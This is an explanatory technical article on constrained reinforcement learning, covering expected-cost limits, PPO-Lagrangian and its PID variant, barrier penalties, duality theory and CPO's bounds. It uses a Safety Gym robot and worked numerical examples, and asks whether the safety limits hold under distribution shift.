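# Safe reinforcement learning with Lagrangian constraints, and whether its safety holds in unseen situations

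## Safety as a limit on expected cost

Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error. A program acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which records unsafe behaviour. The program should earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost at or below a limit that a person has chosen. Two standard algorithms for this are PPO-Lagrangian, which raises and lowers a penalty on cost during training, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which restricts each change it makes to the program's behaviour. Both fit the program to the situations it meets in training. Whether the limit holds in other situations depends on which quantity it limits.

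### A robot among hazard zones

A small wheeled robot has to reach a marked goal on a floor with hazard zones. This example is based on OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated environments in which a robot moves through clutter and incurs a cost, separate from its reward, whenever it does something unsafe.

At each time step the robot is in a state s, which consists of its position and speed and the locations of the goal and the zones. It takes an action a, such as a push from its motors. The policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Here the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights. The transition probabilities P give the probability of each next state after an action. They reflect the physics, such as how far a push carries the robot and how much its wheels slip. An episode is one run, from a starting state until the robot reaches the goal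 or runs out of time.

Suppose the robot receives reward for progress towards the goal and a cost of 1 for every step inside a hazard zone. Training uses the total reward and total cost over an episode. It usually discounts these totals by multiplying each reward or cost t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.995, an event 138 steps away counts about half as much as the same event now. J_R(π) is the expected discounted total of reward under the policy π, and J_C(π) is the expected discounted total of cost. "Expected" means averaged over everything random, including the starting state and wheel slip.

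The algorithms rely mostly on another quantity, the advantage, which measures how much more reward or cost an action is expected to bring than the policy's average in that state. Suppose that from its present state the robot can expect a further reward of 6 and a further cost of 4 if it keeps following its policy. If it cuts the next corner and then returns to the policy, it can expect a reward of 7 and a cost of 9. Cutting the corner therefore has an advantage of +1 for reward and +5 for cost, which makes it better than the policy's average on reward but worse on cost.

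### The constrained problem

States, actions, transition probabilities, a reward and a distribution of starting states together make up a Markov decision process, "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds one or more cost functions and a limit on each. With a single cost the problem is

maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

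where d is the cost limit. The inequality is the expected cost constraint, and a violation is an expected or measured cost above d.

Papers in the field trace this formulation to Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which studies a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, small losses and high throughput. The controller minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others. When the number of states is finite and the transition probabilities are known, linear programming finds the best policy. A robot with continuous sensors and unknown physics meets neither condition, so researchers turned to learning algorithms.

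The best policy for a CMDP may have to act at random. Suppose the robot comes to a fork where a short route through the hazard zones brings a reward of 10 and a cost of 20, a long way round brings a reward of 6 and no cost, and the limit on expected cost is 10. Always taking the short route breaks the limit, while always taking the long one earns less than the limit allows. A policy that picks either route with equal probability earns 8 on average at an average cost of 10, and no other policy that keeps the limit does better. In general, a theorem in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that if any policy satisfies M constraints, then some optimal policy needs at most M more actions than a policy without randomness would use.

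The coin toss also shows that a constraint on expected cost does not limit the cost of any single episode. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), the technical paper behind Safety Gym, mentions constraints that do bear on single episodes, including limits on the probability of a large total cost, on the average cost over the worst episodes, and on the expected cost in each state separately. The plain average is still the usual choice. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) calls maximising expected reward under safety constraints a prevalent approach in a field with many ways to formulate the constraint.

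### What the constraint refers to

The notation J_C(π) shows the expected cost as a function of the policy alone, but its value also depends on one cost function C, one set of transition probabilities P, and one distribution of starting states, usually written μ. The definition has kept this form since the 1990s, and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists exactly one of each. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the expected cost as J_c(π, f) to include the dynamics f, and requires the policy to meet the limit under the true dynamics, which the learner does not know.

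For the robot, each of the three is easy to disturb.

- **The cost function.** If the designers gave no cost to a staircase, a robot that falls down it every time can still satisfy the constraint.
- **The transition probabilities.** On a wet floor the same push carries the robot further. The policy gives the same action probabilities as before, and the robot slides into zones that it used to miss.
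- **The starting states.** Safety Gym draws a fresh layout of objects at the start of every episode, so μ describes the layouts as well as the robot's own position.

Changing μ alone can push a policy over its cost limit. Suppose the limit is 10 and a policy incurs an average cost of 2 in open rooms and 30 in cramped ones. If 90% of the rooms are open, its expected cost is 4.8, which is within the limit. If half are open, its expected cost is 16, which exceeds it. Only the proportion of open rooms differs between the two cases; the policy, the physics and the two kinds of room are the same.

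Discounting also means that a limit allows more unsafe steps late in an episode than early in it. At γ = 0.995, with a cost of 1 for each unsafe step and a limit of 10, the discounted definition allows about ten unsafe steps at the start of a 500-step episode, or about 95 at the end. Not every benchmark discounts costs. Ray and colleagues also allow undiscounted totals and long-run averages, so a figure such as "cost limit 10" means little unless the reader knows which measure it applies to.

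### Why a limit and not a fixed penalty

The older and simpler way to discourage unsafe behaviour is to choose a penalty coefficient λ before training and maximise J_R(π) − λJ_C(π). OpenAI's release post for Safety Gym compares this with a constraint, using the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and the fare is high enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly. A constraint instead lets the designer set an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

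In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) measured how sensitive training can be to the choice of a fixed penalty coefficient. In their Ant-Circle task, a simulated four-legged robot earns reward for running around a circle of radius 10, but the safe region is a strip extending only 3 units either side of the centre, so the best unconstrained behaviour is unsafe. Each step outside the strip adds 1 to the cost, an episode lasts up to 500 steps, and the cost limit is 10. They trained policies with fixed penalties of 1, 5 and 50, applied to a slightly enlarged cost that included the predicted chance of leaving the strip within the next 20 steps. Policies trained with a coefficient of 1 maximised reward but accumulated very large costs, while those trained with a coefficient of 5 kept costs down but never learned to earn any reward.

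The fork in the robot's path shows how such a jump can happen. Under a penalty λ, the short route is worth 10 − 20λ and the long route 6. Below λ = 0.2, the best policy always takes the short route, at a cost of 20. Above 0.2, it always takes the long one, at a cost of 0. At exactly 0.2 the two routes tie, so the coin toss that solves the constrained problem scores no better than either route alone. Ant-Circle is more complicated, and the failure at a penalty of 5 may come partly from the learning process, because a robot penalised heavily for its first clumsy excursions may never learn to run. The experiment did not rule out that some value between 1 and 5 would have worked, but it showed that a designer would have to find that value by training repeatedly.

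Ray and colleagues make the general objection that no formula turns a desired level of safety into the right penalty coefficient before training starts, and that a coefficient that suits the finished policy may still permit a great deal of unsafe behaviour during training. Penalising only the excess over the limit does not solve the problem. According to *CSPO* (2026), smooth penalties of that kind typically match the constrained problem exactly only as the coefficient goes to infinity, and large coefficients make the training signal noisier and the resulting policies too cautious.

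A fair objection is that someone still has to write the cost function, and a badly written one yields an unsafe policy that stays within its cost limit. Ray and colleagues accept that constraints do not solve this problem, but reply that designers can learn costs from human judgements, just as they learn rewards. They conjecture that a learned cost will transfer between tasks better than a learned reward, because a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building.

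### How training changes a policy

Both PPO-Lagrangian and CPO build on methods that were designed to maximise reward alone.

The simplest method is the policy gradient. The robot runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, and the algorithm estimates the advantage of every action taken. It then moves the network's weights along the average of ∇log π(a|s) × Â, where Â is the estimated advantage and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in weight space that makes action a more likely in state s. This makes actions that did better than average more probable and the others less probable. The estimate is reliable only for policies close to the one that collected the data. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reports that repeated steps on one batch often badly damage the policy.

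Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) limits how much each update can change the policy. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) estimate a new policy's performance from the states that the old policy visited, and this estimate becomes inaccurate when the new policy visits different states. They proved that the true performance cannot fall below the estimate by more than 4εγ/(1−γ)² times the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state. Here ε is the largest advantage in absolute value, and the KL divergence measures how far the new action probabilities have moved from the old. At γ = 0.995 the multiple is roughly 159,000ε, so an algorithm that respected the bound would hardly change the policy. TRPO therefore maximises the estimate subject to a fixed limit δ on the average KL divergence. The policies within this limit form the trust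 region. Replacing the proven bound with this limit is a heuristic, but it worked well in their experiments.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) gets a similar effect with less machinery. For each action in the batch it computes the ratio r between the action's new probability and its old one, and it maximises the average of

min( r × Â, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε) × Â ),

where "clip" holds r inside the stated range and ε, here a setting of the algorithm, is typically 0.2. Suppose an action has an advantage of +1. Raising its probability improves the objective until the ratio reaches 1.2, and after that there is nothing more to gain. For an action with an advantage of −1, the gain from making it rarer stops at 0.8. If a bad action has become more likely, the minimum keeps the unclipped term, so the pressure to correct the mistake remains. Across seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random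 policy scores 0 and the best result 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the version with no clipping or penalty −0.39. Clipping removes the incentive to go further and does not stop the ratio from going further, which is why *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns against treating it as a hard trust region or a safety guarantee. The word "proximal" concerns the distance between two successive policies. A policy can change by tiny steps and walk straight into a hazard zone.

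### Three questions about keeping the limit

The claim that a policy stays within its cost limit can refer to its behavior during training, to the finished policy, or to situations that did not occur in training.

Learning can itself cause harm during training. This hardly matters in a simulator, but it matters a great deal for a factory arm that starts out moving at random next to people. Ray and colleagues measure this harm by the average cost over the whole of training. Achiam and colleagues point out that methods which adjust the penalty as they go, which include PPO-Lagrangian, are guaranteed to satisfy the constraint only once they have converged. They designed CPO to stay close to the limit at every update.

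After training, one can freeze the policy, run it for many more episodes and compare its average cost with d. In Safety Gym, these episodes contain layouts that did not appear in training, but they come from the same distribution, and the physics and cost function are unchanged. The test therefore estimates the same J_C(π) that training was meant to limit, and the estimate will be close with enough episodes.

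Outside that distribution, for example on a wetter floor or in more cramped rooms, the policy faces a different CMDP. J_C(π) takes a new value there, and the original inequality does not limit it. This problem would remain even if the conjecture about learned costs proved true, because a cost function that still made sense in a new building would correctly record the robot's collisions but not prevent them. Safety Gym's standard scores measure the final policy's reward and cost, and the cost during training. OpenAI's 2019 post listed safe transfer and distributional shift as open problems.

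## How PPO-Lagrangian adjusts the penalty on cost

PPO-Lagrangian adjusts the penalty coefficient during training, so the designer doesn't have to guess it. The coefficient rises while the measured cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. This adjustment is needed because the coefficient that meets a given limit depends heavily on the task. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues found this in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where they trained policies at 25 fixed coefficients between 0.1 and 10 on eight simulated tasks. Ray and colleagues used PPO-Lagrangian as a baseline on Safety Gym, and *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes the Lagrangian approach as perhaps the most commonly used in the field.

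### From a limit to a penalty

The Lagrangian combines the reward, cost and limit of the constrained problem in one expression,

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0,

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Imagine that a designer picks a policy and an opponent then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy's cost exceeds d, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can push L down without limit by raising λ. If the cost is at or below d, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, and L equals the reward. A designer who expects this opponent will choose the policy with the highest reward among those that keep the limit. The constrained problem is therefore the same as

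max over π of [ min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ) ].

Lagrangian relaxation reverses the order:

min over λ ≥ 0 of [ max over π of L(π, λ) ].

λ is now fixed before the policy is chosen, so λd is a constant and the policy only has to maximise J_R(π) − λJ_C(π). This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each step earns its reward minus λ times its cost, so PPO can work on it. Handling the constraint then means searching for the value of λ.

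Reversing the order can give a higher value than the constrained problem's, but never a lower one, and the difference is called the duality gap. The gap is zero for the fork in the robot's path, where the limit is 10. Taking the short route gives L = 10 − λ(20 − 10) = 10 − 10λ, and taking the long one gives L = 6 + 10λ. The larger of the two is smallest at λ = 0.2, where both equal 8, the same as the average reward from the coin toss. If the robot could not randomise, its best policy within the limit would be the long route, with a reward of 6, and the gap would be 2.

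### One training iteration

PPO-Lagrangian does not solve the inner problem fully before it changes λ. It alternates between small changes to each:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the reward and cost of every step.
2. Average the total cost per episode. This average is the estimate of J_C.
3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is the learning rate of the multiplier.
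4. Estimate a reward advantage A_R and a cost advantage A_C for every action in the batch.
5. Combine them into A = (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ).
6. Take several gradient steps on PPO's clipped objective, using A as the advantage. Then discard the batch and start again.

Step 3 follows from the Lagrangian. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), so λ has to move in the direction of J_C − d to make L smaller. The maximum with zero stops λ from becoming negative, because a negative λ would reward the robot for incurring cost. The limit d appears only in this step, so it affects the policy update only through λ.

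In the earlier example, which also illustrates step 5, cutting the corner has an advantage of +1 for reward and +5 for cost. At λ = 0.1 the combined advantage is (1 − 0.5)/1.1, or about +0.45, and training makes the robot cut the corner more often. At λ = 1 it is (1 − 5)/2 = −2, and training makes the robot do so less often. The sign changes at λ = 0.2. Dividing by 1 + λ changes the size of the combined advantage but not its sign. Stooke and colleagues introduced the division because a large λ can otherwise change the network's parameters so much in one update that learning becomes unstable. With the division, reward has a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ), which always add up to 1.

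Implementations differ in which terms they clip and how many critics they train. The code in OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a software library, clips only the reward term. The unclipped cost term keeps lowering a costly action's probability past the point where PPO's clipping would remove any gain from lowering it further. Stooke and colleagues clip both terms and train two critics, one network to predict future reward from each state and another to predict future cost. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) uses a single critic for reward minus λ times cost, which is simpler, but the critic's predictions become outdated whenever λ changes.

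The cost used to update λ may also differ from the cost that the policy learns to avoid. Stooke and colleagues update λ from undiscounted episode totals, whereas advantages normally discount future costs. A policy can then lower its discounted cost by postponing collisions, without changing the total used to update λ.

### A worked example

This example uses a cost limit of d = 25, a starting multiplier of λ = 1 and a learning rate of η = 0.035, which are settings from Spoor and colleagues' experiments. The mean costs of five successive batches, 60, 50, 40, 25 and 15, are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

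| Iteration | Mean cost | Cost minus limit | Change in λ | New λ | Weight on reward, 1/(1 + λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 1.000 | 50% |
| 1 | 60 | +35 | +1.225 | 2.225 | 31% |
| 2 | 50 | +25 | +0.875 | 3.100 | 24% |
| 3 | 40 | +15 | +0.525 | 3.625 | 22% |
| 4 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 3.625 | 22% |
| 5 | 15 | −10 | −0.350 | 3.275 | 23% |

At iteration 4 the cost is at the limit and λ is at its highest. At iteration 5 the cost is well below the limit, but λ is still more than three times its starting value. λ lags behind the cost because it accumulates past excesses. Unless it hits zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the sum of the excesses so far, here 1 + 0.035 × 65 = 3.275. Only costs below the limit can reduce that sum. If the cost stayed at 15, λ would need seven more iterations to fall back to 1.

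λ can also rise faster than it can fall. Since cost cannot be negative, λ can fall by at most 0.035 × 25 = 0.875 per iteration, but a batch with a mean cost of 200 would raise it by 0.035 × (200 − 25) = 6.125. One batch with a very high cost can therefore make the policy overcautious for many iterations.

Suppose a multiplier of 2 would hold the cost steady at 25. The penalty at iteration 4 is nearly twice as heavy as it should be, so the policy keeps getting more cautious, the cost drops below the limit, and λ starts to fall. When λ reaches 2, the cost is still under 25, so λ keeps falling and the penalty becomes too light. The robot takes more risks, and by the time its cost climbs back to 25, λ is near its lowest point. The cost overshoots the limit, λ starts to rise again, and the cycle repeats.

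A small model makes the cycle explicit. Let e be the excess cost, λ* the multiplier that would hold it steady, and suppose that the cost falls at a rate k(λ − λ*). Since λ rises at a rate ηe, the two equations combine into

e″ = −kηe,

where each prime stands for a rate of change over training time. This is the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring. The excess oscillates for ever with a period of 2π/√(kη), and λ peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does. Stooke and colleagues found this quarter-cycle delay in a Safety Gym task with a 12-jointed, four-legged robot, where cost and multiplier oscillated throughout training.

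Real training has some friction. Stooke and colleagues start from an analysis by Platt and Barr (1988), which gives the equation for a full set of weights θ. If f is the quantity to minimise (here the negative of reward), g the excess cost and α the learning rate of the multiplier, then

θ″ + Aθ′ + αg∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

If the matrix A is positive definite, which roughly means that f + λg curves upwards in every direction, it damps the oscillations until the weights settle where the constraint holds. This property is not guaranteed for a neural network.

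A higher learning rate for λ shortens the cycle but can reduce the reward. In another task with the same robot, Stooke and colleagues found that raising the rate made the oscillations smaller until they disappeared, but eventually lowered the reward. At a high rate, the multiplier jumped between its extremes from one iteration to the next, so the robot spent much of its training learning only to avoid cost. According to the OmniSafe page, a large initial λ or learning rate can leave the reward low, while small ones can leave the cost above the limit.

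The library's code passes the excess to an optimiser, a routine that may rescale each step, instead of applying the update in step 3 directly. With Adam, the usual optimiser for neural networks, a steady excess would move λ by roughly η per iteration, whether the excess was 5 or 50. λ would therefore respond far more slowly than it does in the table.

### Proportional and derivative control

Engineers know this kind of oscillation from control systems, where a controller adjusts an input to keep a measurement at a target. In PPO-Lagrangian the input is λ, the measurement is the mean cost and the target is d. The ordinary update is integral control, since it sets the input from the accumulated error alone. Stooke and colleagues replaced it with a standard controller that has three terms, proportional, integral and derivative, or PID for short:

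λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

Here Δ = J_C − d is the current excess. The term I is the running total of Δ, which the algorithm keeps at or above zero. The term ∂ is the increase in cost since the previous iteration, or zero if the cost fell. The designer chooses the coefficients K_P, K_I and K_D. Setting K_P and K_D to zero and K_I to η gives the ordinary update.

The proportional term makes the penalty depend on the current cost. With K_P = 0.05, K_I = 0.035 and the same five costs, λ would be 3.975, 4.35, 4.375, 3.625 and 2.775. While the cost is above the limit, λ is higher than it would be without this term, and it starts to fall one iteration earlier. (In a real run the costs would change too, since the policy would respond to the different penalties.) In the spring model, the proportional term adds friction, and the equation becomes e″ + kK_P e′ + kηe = 0. Stooke and colleagues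 show that, for the full set of weights, the term adds a matrix to A that can only increase the damping.

The derivative term can raise the penalty before any violation occurs. Suppose that after the fifth iteration the cost rises from 15 to 22, still under the limit of 25. The integral term falls to 3.17 and the proportional term is −0.15. With K_D = 0.1, the derivative term adds 0.7, so λ rises from 2.775 to 3.72, although the ordinary update would have lowered it. Because ∂ is zero when the cost falls, the derivative term never slows the policy's return to safety.

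The proportional and derivative terms cannot replace the integral. When the cost stays at the limit, Δ and ∂ are both zero, so any penalty still needed must come from I. With the proportional term alone, a robot that needed λ = 3 to keep its cost from rising would settle at a cost 60 above the limit, because at K_P = 0.05 a penalty of 3 requires an excess of 60.

In Stooke and colleagues' experiments, proportional control damped most of the oscillations and kept the reward high over a wide range of K_I. Adding the derivative term removed the overshoot in the example they show. Each term adds a coefficient, which Stooke and colleagues chose by hand, and makes the penalty more sensitive to noise. A batch of 20,000 steps contains only 20 episodes of Safety Gym's usual length. If the cost of single episodes has a standard deviation of 30, the batch average has a standard error of about 6.7, and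 the difference between two batch averages has a standard error of about 9.5. A derivative term would react to that noise as though the policy had changed, so Stooke and colleagues smooth both new terms over time. Spoor and colleagues later compared one proportional-integral setting with the ordinary update and found that neither was consistently better across tasks and cost limits.

The right λ also depends on the units of reward. If the designer multiplies all rewards by 10, the best policy stays the same, but the right λ grows tenfold and every coefficient in the controller needs retuning. Stooke and colleagues rescale the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, so that λ = 1 always gives reward and cost equal influence on the update. With this change, training in a simple navigation task was almost identical whether rewards were multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10.

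### Penalties that rise before the limit

PID control still adjusts a multiplier based on the measured cost of each batch. Two methods from 2025 instead calculate the penalty directly from how far the policy is from the cost limit.

*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a barrier, a penalty that grows steeply as the policy's cost approaches the limit from below. If s is the estimated distance below the limit, the barrier is −(1/τ) log s, where τ is a constant the designer sets. Its slope acts as an implicit multiplier of 1/(τs). With τ = 10, the multiplier is 0.1 when the cost is 1 below the limit and 1 when it is 0.1 below. An ordinary logarithmic barrier becomes infinite at the limit, so it could not be used to train a policy that starts out unsafe. The method therefore switches to a straight line of slope τ once s falls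 to 1/τ². It also adds a small bonus for informative actions near the limit. Without the bonus, and with a single constraint, the duality gap is at most 1/τ. A larger τ therefore brings the solution closer to the best one, but makes the barrier more abrupt.

The Lagrangian method can penalise cost even while the constraint holds. In the worked example, λ was still 3.275 at a cost of 15. Yang and colleagues' criticism that the method acts only after a violation is therefore too strong. Its real weakness is that λ depends on past costs rather than on the current distance from the limit. They also state that their method avoids an amount of cumulative violation, compared with Lagrangian methods, that grows without bound as training continues. This can be true only if the Lagrangian method keeps violating the limit forever, so it cannot apply to a run in which the cost settles at or below the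 limit.

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, propose incrementally penalised proximal policy optimisation (IP3O). When the estimated cost exceeds the limit by x, the penalty is κx, where κ is a fixed factor. Below the limit, x is negative and the penalty becomes κα(exp(x/α) − 1), a small reward for staying safe. The pressure to reduce cost is the slope of the penalty, which is κ at the limit and κ exp(x/α) below it. Both the penalty and its slope are continuous at the limit. With α = 0.5, the pressure is 37% of κ half a unit below the limit and about 2% two units below, so a policy well below the limit gains almost nothing from further caution.

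Since κ does not adapt, the designer again has to choose a coefficient, but it only has to be large enough. Hazra and colleagues prove that the method solves the constrained problem if κ is at least the optimal multiplier λ*. Their formula suggests that if κ exceeds λ*, the incentive to reduce cost is stronger at the limit than the incentive to gain reward, so the policy should settle slightly below the limit, by about α ln(κ/λ*). With α = 0.5 and κ twice as large as λ*, this gap is 0.35 units of cost, which hardly matters when the limit is 25.

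### What theory guarantees

Two kinds of theorem support the Lagrangian approach. The first shows that the right multiplier exists. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that a constrained problem has no duality gap if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition). The result is not obvious, because expected reward and cost are neither concave nor convex functions of the policy. For example, averaging two policies' action probabilities in every state need not give a policy whose reward is the average of theirs.

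The proof avoids this problem by describing each policy through its occupation measure, the discounted share of time it spends taking each action in each state. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares. For any two policies, a third policy has shares exactly halfway between theirs, so its reward and cost are also halfway between theirs. The highest achievable reward, plotted against the cost limit, is therefore a concave curve. Its slope at d is λ*, the reward gained per unit of extra permitted cost. At the fork, the curve is a straight line from a reward of 6 at zero cost to a reward of 10 at a cost of 20, with a slope of 0.2.

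A neural network can represent only some policies. Paternain and colleagues show that this limitation has little effect if the network is flexible enough. If it can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total difference of ε in every state, the two policies' occupation measures differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε at γ = 0.99. They also point out that the theorem does not show how to solve the problem, since finding the best policy for a given λ is itself intractable in general.

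*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) says that, given this theorem, constrained reinforcement learning seems fundamentally no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the right multipliers. But the right multiplier may not be enough. At the fork, the policies that tie at λ = 0.2 include the one that always takes the short route, which has twice the permitted cost.

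The other kind of theorem concerns the algorithm. *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes* (Borkar, 2005) analyses a method that learns a policy and a multiplier together, using the theory of random processes that run at different speeds. The method used a table of states rather than a neural network. The analysis also relies on the envelope theorem from economics. Let D(λ) be the largest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach at a given λ. When λ changes slightly, the best policy changes too, but to first order only the direct effect of λ changes D, so the slope of D is −(J_C − d), measured at the best policy. λ therefore has to move more slowly than the policy, so that the policy has time to adapt to each value of λ. The update in step 3 then moves λ down the slope of D towards its minimum.

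Tessler and colleagues prove that the network's weights and λ converge with probability one to a fixed point if the noise is bounded, the updates remain stable and the learning rates meet the following conditions. Both rates must shrink towards zero, slowly enough that their sums are infinite but fast enough that the sums of their squares are finite, and the ratio of λ's rate to the policy's rate must also tend to zero. For example, the rates at iteration n could be 1/n for λ and 1/n^0.6 for the policy. The policy at the fixed point meets the cost limit if rewards are bounded and every local minimum of the expected cost, as a function of the network's weights, is within the limit. It is not guaranteed to earn the most reward possible.

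Deep reinforcement learning breaks several of these conditions. Two constant learning rates, such as the 0.035 for λ and 0.0003 for the networks that Spoor and colleagues list, keep a constant ratio. PPO takes a limited number of clipped steps per batch and does not find the best policy for the current λ. Its critic networks make errors that do not average out. The condition on local minima is the hardest to check. A network might reach weights where the cost is 40, above a limit of 25, and every small change raises it further. Increasing λ would not help then. Tessler and colleagues give an example where the condition is plausible. A robot with a limit on average motor torque can always meet that limit by applying no torque, provided that gradient descent can reach that policy from any starting weights. A robot that must keep moving to avoid an approaching vehicle has no such simple safe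 policy.

### Why policies violate the limit during training

Even if every condition held, the convergence theorem would describe only where training ends. Stooke and colleagues set a stricter aim, that every policy during training should stay within the cost limit. They point out that a slow multiplier makes this harder, because many policies may exceed the limit before the penalty takes full effect. Slower updates of λ therefore strengthen the proof of convergence but prolong the violations during training. CPO avoids this delay by recomputing its multiplier at every update.

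What the update of λ does control is the average cost over training. Each iteration raises λ by at least η times the excess, so over K iterations

average excess ≤ (final λ − initial λ)/(ηK).

In the worked example this gives (3.275 − 1)/(0.035 × 5) = 13, which is exactly the average of the five excesses. Spoor and colleagues train for 35 million steps in batches of 20,000, or 1,750 iterations. If λ rose from 1 to 10 in such a run, the average excess could be at most 0.15. This bound follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds however badly the policy learns. It is useful only if λ does not grow too large, however, and λ grows forever if no policy can meet the limit.

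*Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) also gives a guarantee on violations averaged over episodes, for several agents that learn together with a relative of PPO. The guarantee assumes Slater's condition and allows for imperfect learning, as long as each policy falls short of the best response to the current multipliers by no more than a fixed amount.

The average cost can meet the limit even when individual policies exceed it by a lot. Suppose the robot at the fork always finds the best policy for the current λ, without noise or estimation error. Let η = 0.01 and start at λ = 0.15. The short route is best, the cost is 20, and λ rises by 0.01 × 10 to 0.25. Now the long route is best, the cost is 0, and λ falls back to 0.15, so the cycle repeats indefinitely. The average cost is 10, exactly the limit, but every second policy has a cost of 20, twice the limit. If training stops on one of those policies,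 the robot will always drive through the hazard zones. Networks change more gradually, so the jumps are smaller, but Spoor and colleagues also conclude that Lagrangian methods are "not strict constraint enforcers by design" and ask whether practitioners should train with a tighter limit than the one they need.

The multiplier λ is not part of any policy the designer keeps. The standard network takes in the state and outputs action probabilities, and λ affected only how the network's weights changed during training. If the robot's cost rises after training ends, the penalty no longer increases in response.

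## How constrained policy optimisation bounds each update

PPO-Lagrangian raises the penalty only after a policy has been run and its cost exceeds the limit. CPO is designed to avoid that delay. Before each update, it predicts the new policy's cost from data collected by the current policy, and searches for the best policy whose predicted cost is within the limit. Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on the error in this prediction.

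### Predicting the cost of the next policy

Let π be the current policy and π′ a candidate to replace it. The difference between their expected costs is exactly

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = 1/(1−γ) × average of A_C(s, a),

where A_C is the cost advantage under the current policy π. The average covers the states that π′ visits and the actions that π′ takes in them, and later steps count for less because of discounting. The factor 1/(1−γ) is the total weight of all steps in a discounted sum, which is 100 at γ = 0.99. If the actions of π′ have an average cost advantage of 0.03, its expected cost is therefore 3 higher than that of π.

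The algorithm cannot compute this average because π′ has not run yet, and its batch contains only the states that π visited. It can correct for the difference in actions by weighting each one by the ratio of its probability under π′ to its probability under π, as PPO does. It has no such correction for the states, so it uses the states from π. A robot that starts to cut corners more often will also spend more time in the narrow gap behind the corner, and the prediction does not account for that extra time.

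The error depends on how much the two policies differ. Let D be the share of probability that moves from some actions to others when π′ replaces π, averaged over the states that π visits. A single different action can change every later state, so the shares of time that the two policies spend in each state can differ by up to 2γD/(1−γ) in total. Let ε be the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that π′ has in any state. An error in the shares then changes the average cost advantage by at most ε times its size. Together these steps give

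J_C(π′) ≤ J_C(π) + 1/(1−γ) × (average of A_C over the old states) + 2γεD/(1−γ)².

Trust region methods limit the KL divergence rather than D. This also bounds D, because Pinsker's inequality implies that D is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the average KL divergence over the same states.

This bound improves on the one behind TRPO, which contains the largest divergence in any state, a maximum that cannot be determined from any batch of data. The new bound uses an average over visited states instead. TRPO already limits that average in practice, so the new bound gives some justification for what had been a heuristic choice. The new bound still contains a maximum over all states, inside ε, and it compares two policies in the same environment.

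### The update

If every update kept the predicted cost plus the error term below d, a policy that started within the limit would never violate the constraint. Achiam and colleagues describe this update but do not use it, because its steps could be very small. Suppose that γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and the current cost is 2 below the limit. The error term is then about 1,400 × √KL, so the average KL divergence can be at most 0.000002 unless the update also lowers the predicted cost.

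CPO drops the error term and relies on a trust region instead. Its update is

maximise the average of A_R(s, a)

subject to J_C(π) + 1/(1−γ) × average of A_C(s, a) ≤ d

and average KL divergence ≤ δ.

This update is the TRPO update with one extra constraint, and all its averages use the states that π visited. If the current cost is 22, the limit is 25 and γ = 0.99, the new policy's average cost advantage can be at most 0.03. The 2017 experiments used a divergence limit of δ = 0.01, about 5,000 times what the literal update would allow in the example above.

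### What the worst-case bound is worth

Because the trust region limits the divergence, the bound also limits how far one update can overshoot. Proposition 2 of the CPO paper states that

J_C(π_next) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1−γ)².

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, √(2δ) is about 0.141, and the permitted excess is 0.141 × 0.99 × 0.1/0.0001, or about 140. If the cost of a step is at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1−γ) = 100, so even a policy that was unsafe at every step would satisfy the bound.

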